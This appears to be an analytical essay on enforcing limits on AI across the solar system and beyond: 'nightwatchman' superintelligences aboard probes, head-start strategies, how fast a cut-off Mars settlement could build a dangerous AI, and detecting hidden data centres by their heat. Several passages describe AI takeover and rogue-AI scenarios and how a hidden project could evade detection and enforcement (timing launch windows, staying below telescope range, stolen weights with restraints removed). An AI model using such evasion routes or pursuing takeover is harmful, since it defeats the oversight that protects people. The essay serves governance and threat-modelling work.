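The space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project lists on its website under "Speculative Analysis", suggests sending an enforcer with each interstellar probe. The passage quoted by Forethought suggests requiring that "all probes sent to colonize other star systems carry a nightwatchman ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This nightwatchman would protect only property, by stopping a colony from sending out probes to seize what belongs to others. The idea is older than the supplement. A separate proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, was written without knowledge that the researchers Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered something very similar in 2022, under nearly the same name.

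Forethought's essay of August 2026 gives the nightwatchman a wider role. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "nightwatchman state" does nothing but enforce contracts, protect property and defend against attack. Forethought's version would enforce property rights and stop anyone from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

Forethought favours prevention because it thinks punishment would fail over long distances. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, neighbouring civilisations might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Each would also prefer to spend its resources on its own defences and leave punishment to others. If the offence were triggering vacuum decay, nobody would survive to punish it. If defenders have the advantage in space, a colony could torture simulated minds behind defences that outsiders could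 not break.

Forethought cites a remark by Kevin Kohler that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. In three months light travels a quarter of a light-year, far beyond Neptune but only a seventeenth of the way to Proxima Centauri. By this measure, one government could rule every planet in the solar system but no other star system. However, the ships that carried orders to Australia could also carry soldiers, and if the limit applies to soldiers as well as messages, even Mars is outside it. Forethought adds that nobody knows how quickly a government's hold weakens as delays grow.

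### What the nightwatchman would do

Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a nightwatchman superintelligence. It would keep enough power to defeat anyone else in the new colony, which strategists call a decisive advantage. To keep that advantage, it might have to monitor industrial growth and the creation of other superintelligences, and ensure that each new one either shared its aims or was too weak to interfere. It would probably also audit how the colonists used their computers. It would let no ship leave for another star without a copy of itself aboard, so enforcement would spread as fast as settlement. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else.

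This system licenses superintelligence rather than banning it, but it could in principle enforce a ban too. It is a form of resident enforcement that needs no orders from Earth, so it could act as quickly at Proxima Centauri as on the Moon.

Distance would still limit how late a nightwatchman could leave. Forethought warns against sending probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a latecomer. Very slow probes, and probes that cannot copy themselves, would be harmless, but nobody knows how capable a probe must be before it becomes dangerous. How long Earth could wait depends on how much faster the nightwatchman is than the colonists' ship. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri, and a nightwatchman at twice that speed would take 21, so it could leave up to 21 years later and still arrive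 first. If the colonists already had the fastest ships, a nightwatchman that left later could not arrive first.

Distance would also delay changes to the rules. Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept updates from legitimate authorities, for example when people vote for a new prohibition or a scientist discovers a new way to destroy the universe. It expects scientists to discover most such dangers before anyone leaves the solar system, which would make urgent updates rare. Deciding who may send updates is harder. A nightwatchman 50 light-years away could not tell whether the government that signed an order had since fallen to a coup, and whoever seized power on Earth might also seize the means of signing. If the nightwatchman accepted no updates, any mistake in its original rules would be permanent.

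### Forethought's own objections

Forethought calls its proposal a lock-in event, a choice that later generations could not easily undo. Rules that were too broad and too hard to change could block moral and social progress, while rogue actors would evade or rewrite rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought would therefore delay departures until people had reflected carefully on the rules. Even then, some terms would be hard to define. The supplement concedes that an advanced superintelligence might have to think at length about where exactly to draw the line around torture and slavery.

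The nightwatchmen might also share a flaw. If all of them ran the same software, one bug could affect every settled star at once, and each copy would be strong enough to defeat the people around it. Forethought suggests using different designs but points out that more designs make it more likely that at least one is bad. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail together. With ten independent designs split evenly among the colonies, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one fails, though a single failure would affect only a tenth of the colonies. Variety therefore helps if disasters stay local, but makes things worse if a single rogue colony can destroy all the others, which is the danger that most worries Forethought.

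The third objection concerns surveillance. A nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility around its star, and some people would value the future less if they had to live that way. In another forum discussion, one reader suggested a gentler system that would hold little information, delete anything irrelevant at once, and alert others without having much power itself. The reader later conceded that enforcement might need something "really powerful and really local". Distance strengthens the case for the more powerful system, because help could reach Mars months after an alarm, but the nearest help for a colony at Proxima Centauri might be several light-years away.

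Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without a strong guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules. It hopes engineers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a nightwatchman would keep to those rules.

### Whether anyone could trust it before departure

Forethought's standard requires the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. As in Ord's calculation, the allowance for each star shrinks as the number of stars grows. If people settled a hundred stars and accepted a 1 per cent chance that any nightwatchman ever failed, each nightwatchman could have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during its existence. Engineers could not establish such a figure by testing, so they would have to rely on proof, backups and error correction. A proof shows only that software meets its specification,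 and people would have to write that specification before the ship left.

A mistake would be unusually harmful. *On owning galaxies*, a sceptical essay on plans to divide up the universe, warns, as Scher and colleagues do, that a superintelligence might have goals that would lead it to wipe people out. A nightwatchman with such goals would itself be a rogue AI, and its makers would have sent it to every settled star with orders to stay in charge.

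A reader of Forethought's essay suggested experimenting inside the solar system first, letting people's resources grow tenfold at a time and pausing after each step to see what went wrong. The reader counted about seven more steps before everyone had a full share of a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. Engineers could run similar trials of nightwatchmen among the planets, where they could correct a fault within hours. These trials would find ordinary faults but might miss any that appeared only after centuries without contact.

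A more immediate obstacle is that a regime forbidding superintelligence could not build a superintelligent nightwatchman or JordanStone's galactic governor. Until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, the regime would have to keep people from leaving or send weaker AIs to watch them. An AI perhaps as capable as a human expert, and in control of a settlement's chips, might be enough on Mars, but it would have to detect a forbidden project before the project produced a more capable AI.

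### A head start instead of a ban

The commenter was replying to a post on whether regulating AI might matter more than alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. The post's author assumed that a safe superintelligence could not protect the world from a dangerous one that somebody else built later. If so, the world would need a ban even after researchers had solved alignment.

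The commenter rejected the assumption. An aligned AI able to do AI research and to run industry and security forces could first bring its technology close to the limits of what is possible. It could then build industry using unclaimed resources in space, which would violate no country's sovereignty, though it might breach the Outer Space Treaty unless governments revised it. Any later AI would have far too few resources to compete, even if its technology became just as good. On this view, people would need a long-lasting ban only if they could not align AI.

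The commenter also explained how wealth would make people safer. Barriers, detectors and sterilisation could keep out engineered diseases. A rich defender could find nearly every software flaw that a poor attacker might find, and build millions of interceptors for each attempted nuclear strike. People could also move far away in space or store backup copies of their minds.

The post's author gave two answers. The first was that an AI aligned to people would have to respect their fears, and most people would be frightened by a powerful and alien industry growing in space, even if it were legal and harmless. Persuading voters and governments to allow it would take a long time and might be impossible. The commenter replied that growth on this scale could let one power safely disarm its rivals, which would end the balance of nuclear deterrence. Governments would then have to choose between expanding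 rapidly and making a deal with their rivals that each side could verify or trust. Without a deal, every option would look frightening.

If the public were reluctant, a government or company that did not need public consent could start sooner than others and might get the head start. Plan A tries to avoid a single winner. According to the AI Futures Project, it would let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each side could destroy the other's computers. Under such a plan, only a coalition could hold the head start, and its members would have to agree on how to use it.

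The author's second answer was that an AI able to take over the world might still be unable to build a large industrial base in space. This is plausible, because a takeover might need only hacking and persuasion, while industry in space needs launches, factories and time. If so, rogue AI would become dangerous before the protective lead existed, and a ban would have to last through the period in between. The length of that period depends largely on how fast industry can grow off Earth.

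### How far a head start would reach

If industry doubled every year, an illustrative rate, a ten-year head start would give the leader about 1,000 times a newcomer's resources. That lead could last within the solar system, because the Sun has 99.8 per cent of the mass and nearly all the energy, and whoever collected most of its light would leave little for anyone else. But a rogue project that reached another star would have an unused supply of energy and material. Once each side was using all the energy of its own star, the leader would lose its early advantage unless it had also claimed other stars. A head start therefore protects people as far as the leader's industry extends, and beyond that attacking may be much harder than defending.

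The commenter's case also assumes that the newcomer at best equals the leader's technology. Someone in the forum discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on rivalry in space, considered the opposite case. If this person controlled a Dyson swarm run by AI of roughly human ability, they would not fear Earth's economy, but they would fear a superintelligence on Earth. This is a difficulty for a restraint regime, because a coalition that limited its own AI while expanding into space would be in much the same position. It would have far more factories than any rogue project but might have less capable AI.

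Forum users also disagree about whether a lead would last. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that one actor could dominate permanently, because of radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets. Another cites an economic argument that an actor with more than half of all resources would gain a growing share of world output if it did not trade. That commenter guesses that the decisive lead would come on Earth, before anyone needed space. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) covers several advantages of moving first, including scarce orbital slots and materials that need not be launched from Earth. It also covers how rivals might respond, such as by jamming, hacking and striking launch sites. A leader would be most vulnerable to these responses while its industry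 still depended on launches from Earth.

### Weapons that wealth cannot stop

More resources help only if defence improves with spending. Software is the commenter's best example. If a small attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, a defender who searches a thousand times as hard in the same way has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing it. The advantage shrinks if software contains very many flaws or the attacker looks where the defender does not.

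No amount of spending would stop vacuum decay, if it is possible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that somebody with the most advanced technology could trigger it on purpose. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* adds faster-than-light travel, which might allow attacks that nobody could detect in time. It also warns that people may never be able to prove that one of the dangers it lists is impossible, perhaps even with a superintelligence's help. Most physicists doubt that faster-than-light travel is possible, but a single weapon of this kind would let a small group destroy a far richer civilisation.

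The commenter answers that the richer civilisation would discover such a weapon first, and could then ban it through a treaty enforced by AI or, failing that, by force. It probably would discover it first, since it would do far more research. But a ban adopted on Earth would take 50 years to reach a colony 50 light-years away, and researchers there might make the same discovery in the meantime. To stop them, the richer civilisation would need an enforcer already in the colony.

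## Whether a hidden project could finish before anyone arrived

If no enforcer is already at a settlement, Earth has to send one, and the ship has to arrive before the AI project finishes. Engineers can calculate the travel time accurately, but the project could take anywhere from weeks to many years, because nobody knows how fast AI improves when its builders cannot add more chips.

### How long a ship takes

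Present-day spacecraft coast for most of a journey. The simplest low-energy route between two planets is the Hohmann transfer, which follows half of an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and the destination's orbit at the other. The ship fires its engines once to leave and once to match speed on arrival. The trip lasts half the time that a full lap of the ellipse would take, which in years is

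$$T = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1 + r}{2}\right)^{3/2}$$

where *r* is the destination's distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), and one AU is Earth's own distance. For Mars, *r* is 1.524 and the trip takes 259 days.

The ship must leave at a time that lets it reach the far end of the ellipse just as Mars does. Launch windows for making this trip with relatively little fuel come every 26 months and last only a few weeks. If a violation began just after a window closed, the next ship would leave about 26 months later and arrive about 34 months after the violation began. If it began just before a window opened, a ship that was fuelled and ready could arrive in about nine months. The leaders of a secret project could therefore choose to start just after a window closed.

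Earth could shorten the longest gap by putting police aboard every routine convoy and redirecting them by radio. Some police would then arrive every 26 months whatever happened. Forces stationed permanently on Mars would not have to wait for a convoy.

| Destination | Minimum-energy journey | Time between windows | Longest wait plus journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 3 to 5 days | No long wait | Under a week |
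| Mars | 8.5 months | 26 months | 34 months |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 16 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| Jupiter | 33 months | 13 months | 46 months |
| Saturn | 6.1 years | 12 months | 7.1 years |
| Neptune | 31 years | 12 months | 32 years |

If a launch window has just closed, a spacecraft can reach Ceres sooner than Mars, even though Ceres is much farther away. Mars orbits the Sun at more than half of Earth's rate, so Earth takes over two years to catch up with it. Windows open more often for bodies that orbit more slowly, and almost every year for the outer planets. Voyager 2 reached Neptune in 12 years because it gained speed from Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus during a rare alignment.

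A much faster ship would have to run its engine all the way. If it accelerated at a constant rate *a* for half the distance *d* and braked at the same rate for the other half, the journey would take

$$t = 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{a}}$$

A ship that accelerated at 0.01 g, a hundredth of Earth's surface gravity, for half the trip and braked at the same rate for the other half would cover 1.5 AU, a typical distance to Mars, in 35 days. Its speed would peak at nearly 150 kilometres a second. It could leave on any day, since the trip would take 17 days with Mars at its closest and 47 at its farthest. Travel time grows only with the square root of distance, so Jupiter would be about ten weeks away at most and Neptune a little over five months.

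No existing engine comes close to this. The ship would have to change its speed by a total of about 300 kilometres a second, and a chemical rocket would need more propellant than the mass of Jupiter to do that for one kilogram of cargo. The ion engines on NASA's Dawn probe used propellant far more efficiently, but they accelerated the probe at less than a thousandth of the required rate and changed its speed by only about 11 kilometres a second over the whole mission. An engine with both strong thrust and very fast exhaust would probably need nuclear fusion, and nobody has built a working fusion engine. Missiles that did not brake would arrive somewhat sooner, and beams would arrive in minutes, but using either would be an act of war rather than an inspection.

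### How fast AI has improved on Earth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR found the horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onward. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated a doubling time of about four months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. At the 131-day rate, the horizon would grow about fourfold during a 259-day flight to Mars and about 240-fold in 34 months.

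A settlement with a fixed stock of chips could not keep up that pace, because much of it comes from adding chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from Forethought, divides the trend into parts. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about 4.5 times a year. Better training algorithms have also cut the computation needed threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume. The AI company Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, may be worth another factor of three.

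A cut-off settlement would lose the first factor, growth in compute, entirely, while companies on Earth keep buying more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizon. At that rate, a settlement's horizon would not quite double during a 259-day flight and would grow about 12-fold in 34 months, instead of 240-fold.

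### How much better algorithms alone could do

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, collects three estimates of between three- and fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published the same month, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Published estimates for the main stage of training alone range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Researchers rarely know how much computation a company used, and many of the estimates depend on a handful of models.

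The highest recent figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model's ability falls about 60-fold a year, though this average depends on subjective weights. A secret project would often be catching up to earlier models, so this figure may suit it better than the frontier rate, provided that the project could learn the newer methods.

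A threefold improvement each year is near the centre of the older estimates, and a sixfold improvement is faster but still below Epoch AI's best guess. The table shows how much training efficiency would improve during the shortest and longest trips to Mars. The last row adds Earth's growth in chips for comparison.

| Yearly improvement | After 259 days | After 34 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times, fixed chips | 2.2 times | 22 times |
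| 6 times, fixed chips | 3.6 times | 160 times |
| 13.5 times (algorithms 3, chips 4.5) | 6.3 times | 1,600 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a way to judge these factors, by comparison with the jump from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2, from 2019, wrote grammatical text that meant little, while GPT-4, from 2023, could answer hard questions about law and science. GPT-4's training used 100,000 to a million times as much effective computation as GPT-2's, counting both extra computation and better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, a 22-fold gain is about a quarter of that jump, and a 2.2-fold gain about one-sixteenth. Someone who started well short of a dangerous system would therefore gain little from algorithms during a single flight to Mars.

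Even these factors are generous, because they compare a training run started on the last day with one started on the first, and a run takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that a settlement's chips would need 100 years to train a dangerous system with the algorithms available at the start. For a site with 1,000 H100 chips, worth about $31 million in 2025, that is roughly 150 times the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4.

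The settlers would finish soonest by waiting for better algorithms before training. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would wait about 4.3 years, by which time the run would take 11 months, and they would finish after 5.2 years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, they would finish after 3.5 years. A ship from Earth would reach Mars before either date, even if it had just missed a launch window. If the run would take only six months with the algorithms they had at the start, they would finish soonest by beginning immediately, and no minimum-energy ship could arrive before they finished. The outcome therefore depends more on how close the settlement is to a dangerous system at the start than on how quickly its algorithms improve.

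A small settlement might not manage even threefold progress, because AI companies achieved that rate while their workforces more than doubled every year. Tadepalli's equations allow a rough correction for this. With the paper's central figures, efficiency would improve about 14-fold in 34 months if research effort kept growing as it has. If effort stayed at its starting level and AI gave no extra help, the gain would be only about fourfold, assuming twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. The settlers could instead copy new methods from Earth by radio, but only if people on Earth kept publishing them, which the draft treaty's restrictions on research would limit.

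### Whether research needs large experiments

Discovering better algorithms may also require a lot of computation, and a hidden site would have little to spare. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and that experiments used the rest.

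Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips. They used data from 2014 to 2024 to examine how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek each changed their mix of staff and computing as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above one when a company can readily replace one input with the other and zero when it cannot do so at all.

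The paper's first model counted all research computing alike and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers, human or artificial, could get around a shortage of chips. The second model assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the leading models of the time. It gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more chips. The paper does not establish which model is right. The estimates rest on only 27 observations and on the assumption that each company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with nine-tenths going to experiments, makes that assumption doubtful.

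There is more direct evidence for the second model. By one estimate, algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Some innovations help more as models grow. In the paper's tests, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A site with few chips might not notice such an improvement or benefit much from it.

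However, the researchers' experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the results to models 100,000 times larger. A settlement could also use a design that others had already tested at scale. The evidence therefore casts more doubt on whether settlers could invent a dangerous system than on whether they could copy one. Ho, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, likewise judged that better algorithms had contributed less to progress than extra computation over the previous decade.

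The need for better training data may also limit a hidden project. Epoch AI attributes much of the measured progress to data, on which leading companies spend billions of dollars. Settlers could receive existing datasets by radio, but they could not easily hire thousands of specialists to write new material.

### Starting from a copied model

Anyone with a trained model's weights (its numerical settings) and enough chips to run them can skip the training. A laser link could send the weights to Mars in about a week, or a sympathiser could take them there on a disk before the violation began.

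If someone stole a system on Earth that was already too dangerous to release, breakout time would be only the time needed to install it, remove any restraints and put it to work, perhaps weeks or a few months. A less capable copy would still save time, because the settlers could train a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities and needed about 3 per cent of the computation.

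If distillation saved as much in the illustration above, the 100-year training run would take three years with the algorithms available at the start. The settlers would finish in two years if algorithms improved threefold a year, and in 18 months if they improved sixfold. A ship that could leave at once would reach Mars in time, but one that had just missed a launch window would arrive too late.

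The saving may be smaller for modern systems. Distillation also mainly reproduces what the teacher can do, so it would help most if Earth already had a model close to the forbidden level. Under MIRI's Halt, the best teacher would be the best model that existed when the Halt began. Plan A would keep expert-level systems under guard, and one leaked copy would give a settlement a much better start.

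MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability also falls about tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware, which a cut-off site would not receive. Tadepalli's main source estimates an improvement of about 3.2 times a year with the effect of hardware excluded. At that rate, a settlement that began with 100 copies of an artificial researcher might run about 230 on the same chips by the time a ship arrived from Earth 259 days later, and 2,700 after 34 months.

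### Whether AI could speed up its own development

If those copies could do AI research well, they might improve themselves, and the improved versions might do the same. A self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, with no growth in chips or human staff, is called a software intelligence explosion. Economists study the idea with companies on Earth in mind, but a cut-off settlement would exactly fit its assumption that chips and staff don't grow.

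Each round of AI progress will yield less than the last unless doubling research effort at least doubles what AI can contribute to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the odds of an acceleration were roughly even, and supposed that it might multiply the value of training by another million within a decade, on top of the growth they already expected.

Tadepalli also gets a result near one half, using a model in which progress fades unless two conditions hold. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that human workers don't hold up everything else, and the computing needed to run it must fall quickly enough that a fixed number of chips can supply enough artificial researchers. Recent data put the return on the first at 3.45 and on the second at 1.07, where a return below one means that the condition fails. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both returns exceeded one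 49 per cent of the time, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, which a small hidden site would lack most.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is not yet improving itself fast enough to cause an acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported working four times faster with a model that the calculation places about 16 points above one from early 2025. That is an increase of only about 9 per cent a point, and the researchers think the engineers overestimated. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI's effect on productivity has been growing, so an acceleration could still come soon.

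A settlement with copies of today's models would also need skilled people to run a project. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The models of the 2030s may not need skilled people, and nobody expects a settlement on Mars with its own data centres before then.

### How far ships from Earth could reach

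Three breakout times cover most of the disagreement. In the slow case, settlers need about five years because they have to train a dangerous system from scratch, as in the 100-year illustration with threefold progress. In the middle case, they need two years because they start from a copied model. In the fast case, they need three months because they obtain a nearly dangerous system or their AI speeds up its own development. Allowing five weeks for detection and a decision, a force sent from Earth would have the following reach in each case.

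| Breakout time | Minimum-energy ships | Ships that accelerate at 0.01 g |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, 5 years | Moon, Mars, asteroid belt and Jupiter, but not Saturn | Every planet |
| Middle, 2 years | Moon always; Mars and the asteroid belt if a launch window opens soon enough | Every planet |
| Fast, 3 months | Moon only | Moon and, by about a week, Mars |

In the middle case, a ship would reach Mars in time for somewhat more than half of all possible starting dates. A project that could choose its date would easily avoid those, so officials could not count on stopping it. Better engines would make the most difference in this case, because they would bring every planet within reach, but nobody knows how to build them. In the fast case, even those engines would barely bring Mars within reach, and a project that needed less than about six weeks would succeed even on the Moon. The flight to the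 Moon takes up only a few days of those six weeks, so early detection would help far more than a faster ship.

The slow case gives some support to the view that one authority could police much of the solar system. But it holds only if the regime keeps dangerous weights from leaking, because a single copy could turn it into the fast case. Guarding the weights on Earth may therefore extend enforcement farther than building better ships would.

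Measuring how fast algorithms improve on fixed chips would narrow the range most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion happens, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of the simulations with the slowest improvement, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest improvement had one. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

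Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compare the teams' progress. They admit this would be expensive, and propose asking managers how much faster they would work with twice the staff, twice the computing or both. For Mars, the most direct test would be to give a team a fixed set of chips, permitted models and no outside help for 259 days, and measure how much the team improved the models.

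## Whether hidden computation can be found by its heat

An enforcer cannot send a ship to stop a project until somebody notices the project. Settlers can encrypt their messages and swear their engineers to secrecy, but they cannot run a computer without giving off heat, which telescopes can measure from hundreds of millions of kilometres away. Telescopes could find the largest computers in open space fairly easily, but small computers, and any on the surface of a planet, would be much harder to find. Astronomers who saw a warm object would also have to work out whether it was a computer.

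### Why computers give off heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses to charge and drain its billions of tiny switches ends up as heat. A little may leave the site as radio or laser signals, and the stored results hold almost no energy. *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019), a paper on finding alien technology by its heat, points out that computers now use several orders of magnitude less energy per calculation than in the 1960s. But people run so many more calculations that computers use far more power in total, and nearly all of it still becomes heat.

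Physics does set a lower limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, of IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$E = k T \ln 2$$

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K (27 °C) the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws roughly a kilowatt and performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10⁻¹² joules for each. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would be giving off about 350,000 times the minimum.

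Future computers could therefore do the same work with much less heat, so heat will become a weaker clue as chips improve. A computer at Landauer's limit, with the same thousand erasures per operation, could do the work of a one-gigawatt data centre on about three kilowatts, the power of an electric kettle. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and a settlement cut off from Earth's chip factories would use older hardware.

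### How bright a one-gigawatt site would be

Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, using Epoch AI's figures, ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest operating data centre, with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) gives its size as more than 1.2 gigawatts, though it is unclear how much of SpaceX's equipment in the area is switched on. One gigawatt is therefore a fair round figure for the largest sites of late 2026.

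In space there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a computer can lose it only by radiating it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

$$P = \varepsilon \sigma A T^4$$

Here *A* is the area, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴, and ε measures how well the surface radiates and is close to 1 for a dark surface. At 300 K and with ε = 1, each square metre gives off 459 watts, so a one-gigawatt site needs about 2.2 square kilometres of radiating surface. A flat panel radiating from both faces would be just over a kilometre on each side.

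Wien's law gives the wavelength at which a warm surface shines most brightly, in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre):

$$\lambda = \frac{2{,}898}{T}$$

At 300 K the peak is at 9.7 micrometres, in the infrared and far beyond what human eyes can see. The heat then spreads out in all directions, so that a telescope at distance *d* receives

$$F = \frac{P}{4 \pi d^2}$$

watts per square metre. This is the inverse-square law, under which doubling the distance cuts the brightness to a quarter. From 1 AU away, the site would deliver about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts to each square metre of a telescope's mirror.

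Astronomers already detect objects this faint. Near Earth's orbit, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. A dark asteroid one kilometre across would absorb a little over a gigawatt and re-emit nearly all of it as heat, so it would look about as bright as the site.

One gigawatt covers only the computers, so the site would probably be three or four times as bright as the calculation suggests. Solar panels turn perhaps a quarter of the sunlight they absorb into electricity, so panels supplying one gigawatt would absorb about four and give off the other three as heat. A nuclear power station typically turns a third of its heat into electricity, so a site powered by one would give off about three gigawatts in total.

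### Which telescopes could see it

Astronomers measure brightness at a given wavelength in janskys. A microjansky, a millionth of a jansky, is 10⁻³² watts per square metre per hertz.

NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), which mapped the whole sky in 2010, could reliably detect a source of 1,000 microjanskys at a wavelength of 12 micrometres. The one-gigawatt site, seen from 1 AU, would measure about 10,500 microjanskys at that wavelength, roughly ten times what WISE needed.

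NEO Surveyor, a 50-centimetre telescope that NASA is building to find asteroids that might hit Earth, will be more sensitive. It will sit about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, towards the Sun. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023) puts its detection limit at 110 to 280 microjanskys for wavelengths between 6 and 10 micrometres. The limit varies because dust between the planets also glows at these wavelengths, about ten times more strongly in some directions than in others. The site would give about 4,700 microjanskys at 8 micrometres, or 17 to 43 times the limit. In 2023 NASA planned to launch the telescope in September 2027, and in July 2026 engineers were still inspecting its sunshade on the ground, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*.

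The James Webb Space Telescope is far more sensitive than either. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, describe using it to measure a star of about 145 microjanskys at 10 micrometres in 18 minutes, with an error of about 10 per cent. The site would be 55 times as bright, and Webb can detect sources below one microjansky in a few hours. But its infrared camera sees a patch of sky more than 10,000 times smaller than NEO Surveyor's, so Webb could only examine a site that was already suspected.

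The next table shows how far from the Sun a one-gigawatt site at 300 K would stay bright enough to detect. Its middle columns describe natural bodies at the same distance.

| Distance from the Sun | Natural temperature of a dark body | Size of a dark body that gives off 1 gigawatt | Telescopes sensitive enough to detect the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU (Earth's orbit) | 280 K | 1 km | WISE, NEO Surveyor, Webb |
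| 2.8 AU (asteroid belt) | 170 K | 2.7 km | NEO Surveyor, Webb; WISE marginal |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter's orbit) | 120 K | 5 km | NEO Surveyor where the dust glow is weak; Webb |
| 30 AU (Neptune's orbit) | 50 K | 29 km | Webb only |

Infrared telescopes also cannot point near the Sun, because they must stay cold. NEO Surveyor will point no closer than 45 degrees to the Sun and Webb no closer than 85, so either may be unable to observe an object for months at a time. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023) explains that NEO Surveyor will also search only within 40 degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit.

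NEO Surveyor will report its observations within three days of making them, according to *Visual-band brightnesses of Near Earth Objects* (2024). Detecting a large site in open space might therefore take only a week or two, if the telescope can see it.

### Smaller sites

A forbidden project might use far less than a gigawatt. A site's brightness is proportional to its power, so the distance at which a telescope can see it grows with the square root of that power. The table allows one kilowatt for each H100 and compares the computing a site could do with the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

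| Power | H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Equivalent dark asteroid near Earth's orbit | Range of NEO Surveyor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kilowatts | 50 | About 8 months | 7 m | 0.03 to 0.05 AU |
| 1 megawatt | 1,000 | 12 days | 31 m | 0.13 to 0.2 AU |
| 100 megawatts | 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 310 m | 1.3 to 2 AU |
| 1 gigawatt | 1 million | 17 minutes | 1 km | 4 to 6.5 AU |

Mars never comes closer to Earth than about 0.37 AU, which is too far for NEO Surveyor to see a one-megawatt site even if the site floated in empty space. A site of that size could break the treaty's limit in under two weeks, and might be all that settlers with a stolen copy of a nearly dangerous model would need.

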